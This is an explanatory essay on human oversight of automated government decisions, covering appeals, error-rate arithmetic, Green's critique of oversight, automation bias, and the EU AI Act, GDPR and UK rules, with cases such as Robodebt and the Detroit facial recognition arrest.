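A useful explanation tells the person what to correct. A parent who is told "We have no record of your return from Dublin after 3 August" can send a payslip or a letter from school, but "Our system identified a change in your circumstances" gives her nothing to answer. A claimant can often check an explanation with much less effort than an official can, because she already knows, for example, whether she came home. UK organisations that automate significant decisions must clearly explain the logic and consequences. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), notes that this duty may discourage some of them from automating.

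An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision and can change it. Even then, Green argues, a right to human review places the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and a family may spend months without income while waiting.

Organisations can carry some of that burden. South Africa's social security agency tried to run its Social Relief of Distress grant entirely through a digital application, with automated vetting. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The ruling came in January 2025, nearly five years after the grant began, and the government's appeal was still pending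 in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). One lawsuit can cover everyone who applies, whereas the Robodebt tribunal cases corrected one debt at a time, but it can take longer than many claimants can wait.

### What a low number of appeals means

Agencies may point to a small number of successful appeals as proof that a system works. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions.

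| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of wrong decisions that people appeal | 5% | 25% |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals, if 80% of these succeed | 40 | 40 |

Both agencies could announce that appeals had overturned only 0.4% of decisions. System A is actually wrong in 10% of cases, and system B in 2%. The number of wrong decisions is

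successful appeals / (share of wrong decisions appealed × success rate)

For system A, this is 40 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 1,000. The agency knows the 40 but not the 5%, because it doesn't know about the wrong decisions that nobody appealed. It could estimate the error rate by having independent staff re-examine a random sample of all its decisions. If they found 30 mistakes in 300 cases, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%.

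Those appeals could fall further if the public lost faith in the process, so a drop in appeals after a scandal might mean either that the agency had fixed the system or that claimants had given up on it.

### Pausing a system and publishing a register

The share of appeals that succeed is a more useful warning than the number that succeed. An agency could commit in advance to stop new suspensions once people had appealed at least 20 times on the same ground and won more than half of those appeals. The minimum of 20 makes it less likely that chance would trigger the rule. If the normal success rate is 30%, at least three of the first five appeals will succeed about 16% of the time by chance. With 20 appeals, the chance of more than half succeeding is under 2%.

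In Robodebt, people won about four in five of the tribunal cases about averaging, so a rule that paused a scheme when claimants won a high share of cases would have stopped it much sooner. Because the government tried to avoid rulings on Robodebt, the rule should also count cases the agency concedes early as wins for the claimant. A high success rate justifies a pause while someone checks a random sample of decisions, though it doesn't measure how many are wrong overall.

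HMRC's decision to stop opening new Child Benefit enquiries shows that an agency can pause quickly, but the pause presumably let some people who had emigrated keep their payments for longer. The ICO also suggests having a manual process ready in case reviewers find a serious fault, but an agency that has lost its experienced staff may not have such a process.

Public registers list the algorithms an agency uses and describe their purpose. They help journalists and campaigners find systems that individual claimants never see, but they can also give false reassurance. According to the register entry for Avola, the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a civil society worker objects that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or the report they may have to write if they disagree with the system.

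A better register entry would include the average time per case, the override rate and the results of random audits. Bad figures might reduce trust, and that would be warranted. A register that showed how systems differ could also keep distrust from spreading to systems that don't deserve it, as a similar note did in experiments by Longoni and colleagues.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

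Many of these measures assume that officials can correct an algorithm if they have enough time, information and protection. Green doubts it. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The argument against them runs as follows:

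1. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff.
2. Oversight policies then ask the same staff to recognise when the algorithm is wrong, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.
3. In most research, people do this badly. They follow poor advice, reject good advice, and remain prone to automation bias even after training.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise struggle to defend.
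5. When something goes wrong, the person who signed the decision takes the blame.

Green's example of the third step is from London, where police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Some guidance treats frequent human disagreement with a system as a sign that oversight is meaningful. Green thinks a system that needs many corrections should instead be improved or withdrawn. A target for disagreement could also cause errors. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases and officers must override it in ten, at least five of their overrides will be wrong.

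Green uses Austria's Public Employment Service to show how agencies benefit from both arguments. The service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers, and praised it as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review. It is unclear why staff should be able to correct the algorithm if it was more precise than they were, and its precision was a weaker reason to adopt it if it was only a second opinion.

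When a government algorithm makes a mistake, the blame can fall on the people who used it. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

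This complicates link 3, because Green describes agencies that hold officials responsible because they were supposed to check. An official who had read about the Detroit detective might examine the next match more carefully. Human oversight rules could therefore weaken link 3 while treating front-line staff unfairly.

### Can staff do the job?

The main reply to Green is that some staff do catch errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were too low, as Green acknowledges. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites another study of the same county, in which workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they sent for investigation. The gap was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. These workers were clearly not accepting the scores automatically, although a smaller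 gap does not prove that each decision was right.

The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial also used their score well, unlike most of the bail judges. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad. Some people can, and an agency should find out whether its own staff can before relying on their oversight.

Green's point about blame still holds. Even if Allegheny's workers caught most errors, the county's leaders would be responsible for choosing the tool and for any fault that staff could not reasonably detect.

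Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. In the first, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test for that improvement with members of the public, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch.

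In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body reviews and approves it. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Under the first stage's duty to publish evidence, critics of Robodebt would have seen the department's own 2014 analysis of averaging errors before the scheme began, if officials had disclosed it. The second stage is less certain to help, because the Dutch politicians who demanded stricter checks in 2013 might well have approved the risk model. The process would also delay useful tools, such as the one in Grimon and Mills's trial.

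### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU chose to rely on human oversight, but it tried to take automation bias into account. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many that governments use in areas such as public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

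- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not explicitly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, which is unlikely to be enough if automation bias persists after training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the provision more strictly, because the same article says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively".

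They also think the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but the agency using the system controls workload, training and how supervisors treat mistakes. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

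Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision doesn't show that an official deferred to the machine, and people may disagree about whether it was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If it invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The person overseeing it may still think the selection fair, and EU discrimination law need not follow the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at records such as how long officials spent on each decision. They suggest that testing people's susceptibility to automation bias could become the gold standard, but doubt that regulators will demand anything so expensive. An agency could run such a test by planting errors, since it would know the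 right answers.

The provision could also lead providers to design systems that encourage officials to distrust good advice, in order to show that they had prevented automation bias. The Act names no other bias, so it treats wrongly following a system as a greater concern than wrongly rejecting it.

### When Article 14 will apply

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the main government ones, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

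Older systems have longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a benefits agency starts using a risk model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it could have until August 2030 to meet Article 14.

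The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also weakens a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

Even after 2030, the Act will cover only systems that meet its definition of AI. A fixed formula like Robodebt's income averaging might not meet that definition.

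### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Green calls this protection flimsy because an agency might avoid it by having somebody approve each output without reading the file.

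The EU's Court of Justice has made that harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still count as automated under the GDPR. By this reasoning, the Polish job centres where clerks overrode the algorithm in fewer than one in 100 cases might have had trouble showing that people were making the decisions. But in court, as in research, a high rate of agreement doesn't establish whether clerks deferred to the algorithm or reached the same conclusion themselves.

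Since 5 February 2026, people in the UK subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing have had the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. An agency can therefore reduce its duties by adding a reviewer, which gives it a reason to overstate the reviewer's role.

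The ICO does not accept a token reviewer. Its *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who properly reviews candidates who do well but approves the rejection of every candidate a system has marked red. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A benefits office could easily review claims in the same way, examining only those it intends to pay. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies draft guidance on automated decisions, reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

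Most of the systems studied so far in courts and agencies are decision aids with a real person in charge, so these safeguards would often not apply to them. Huq looks instead to the *Tameside* duty, an older rule of English public law under which officials must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding. A mother whose Child Benefit had stopped might argue that an officer broke this duty by accepting the travel data without opening her payroll record, but she would have to go to court to find out whether that argument would succeed.
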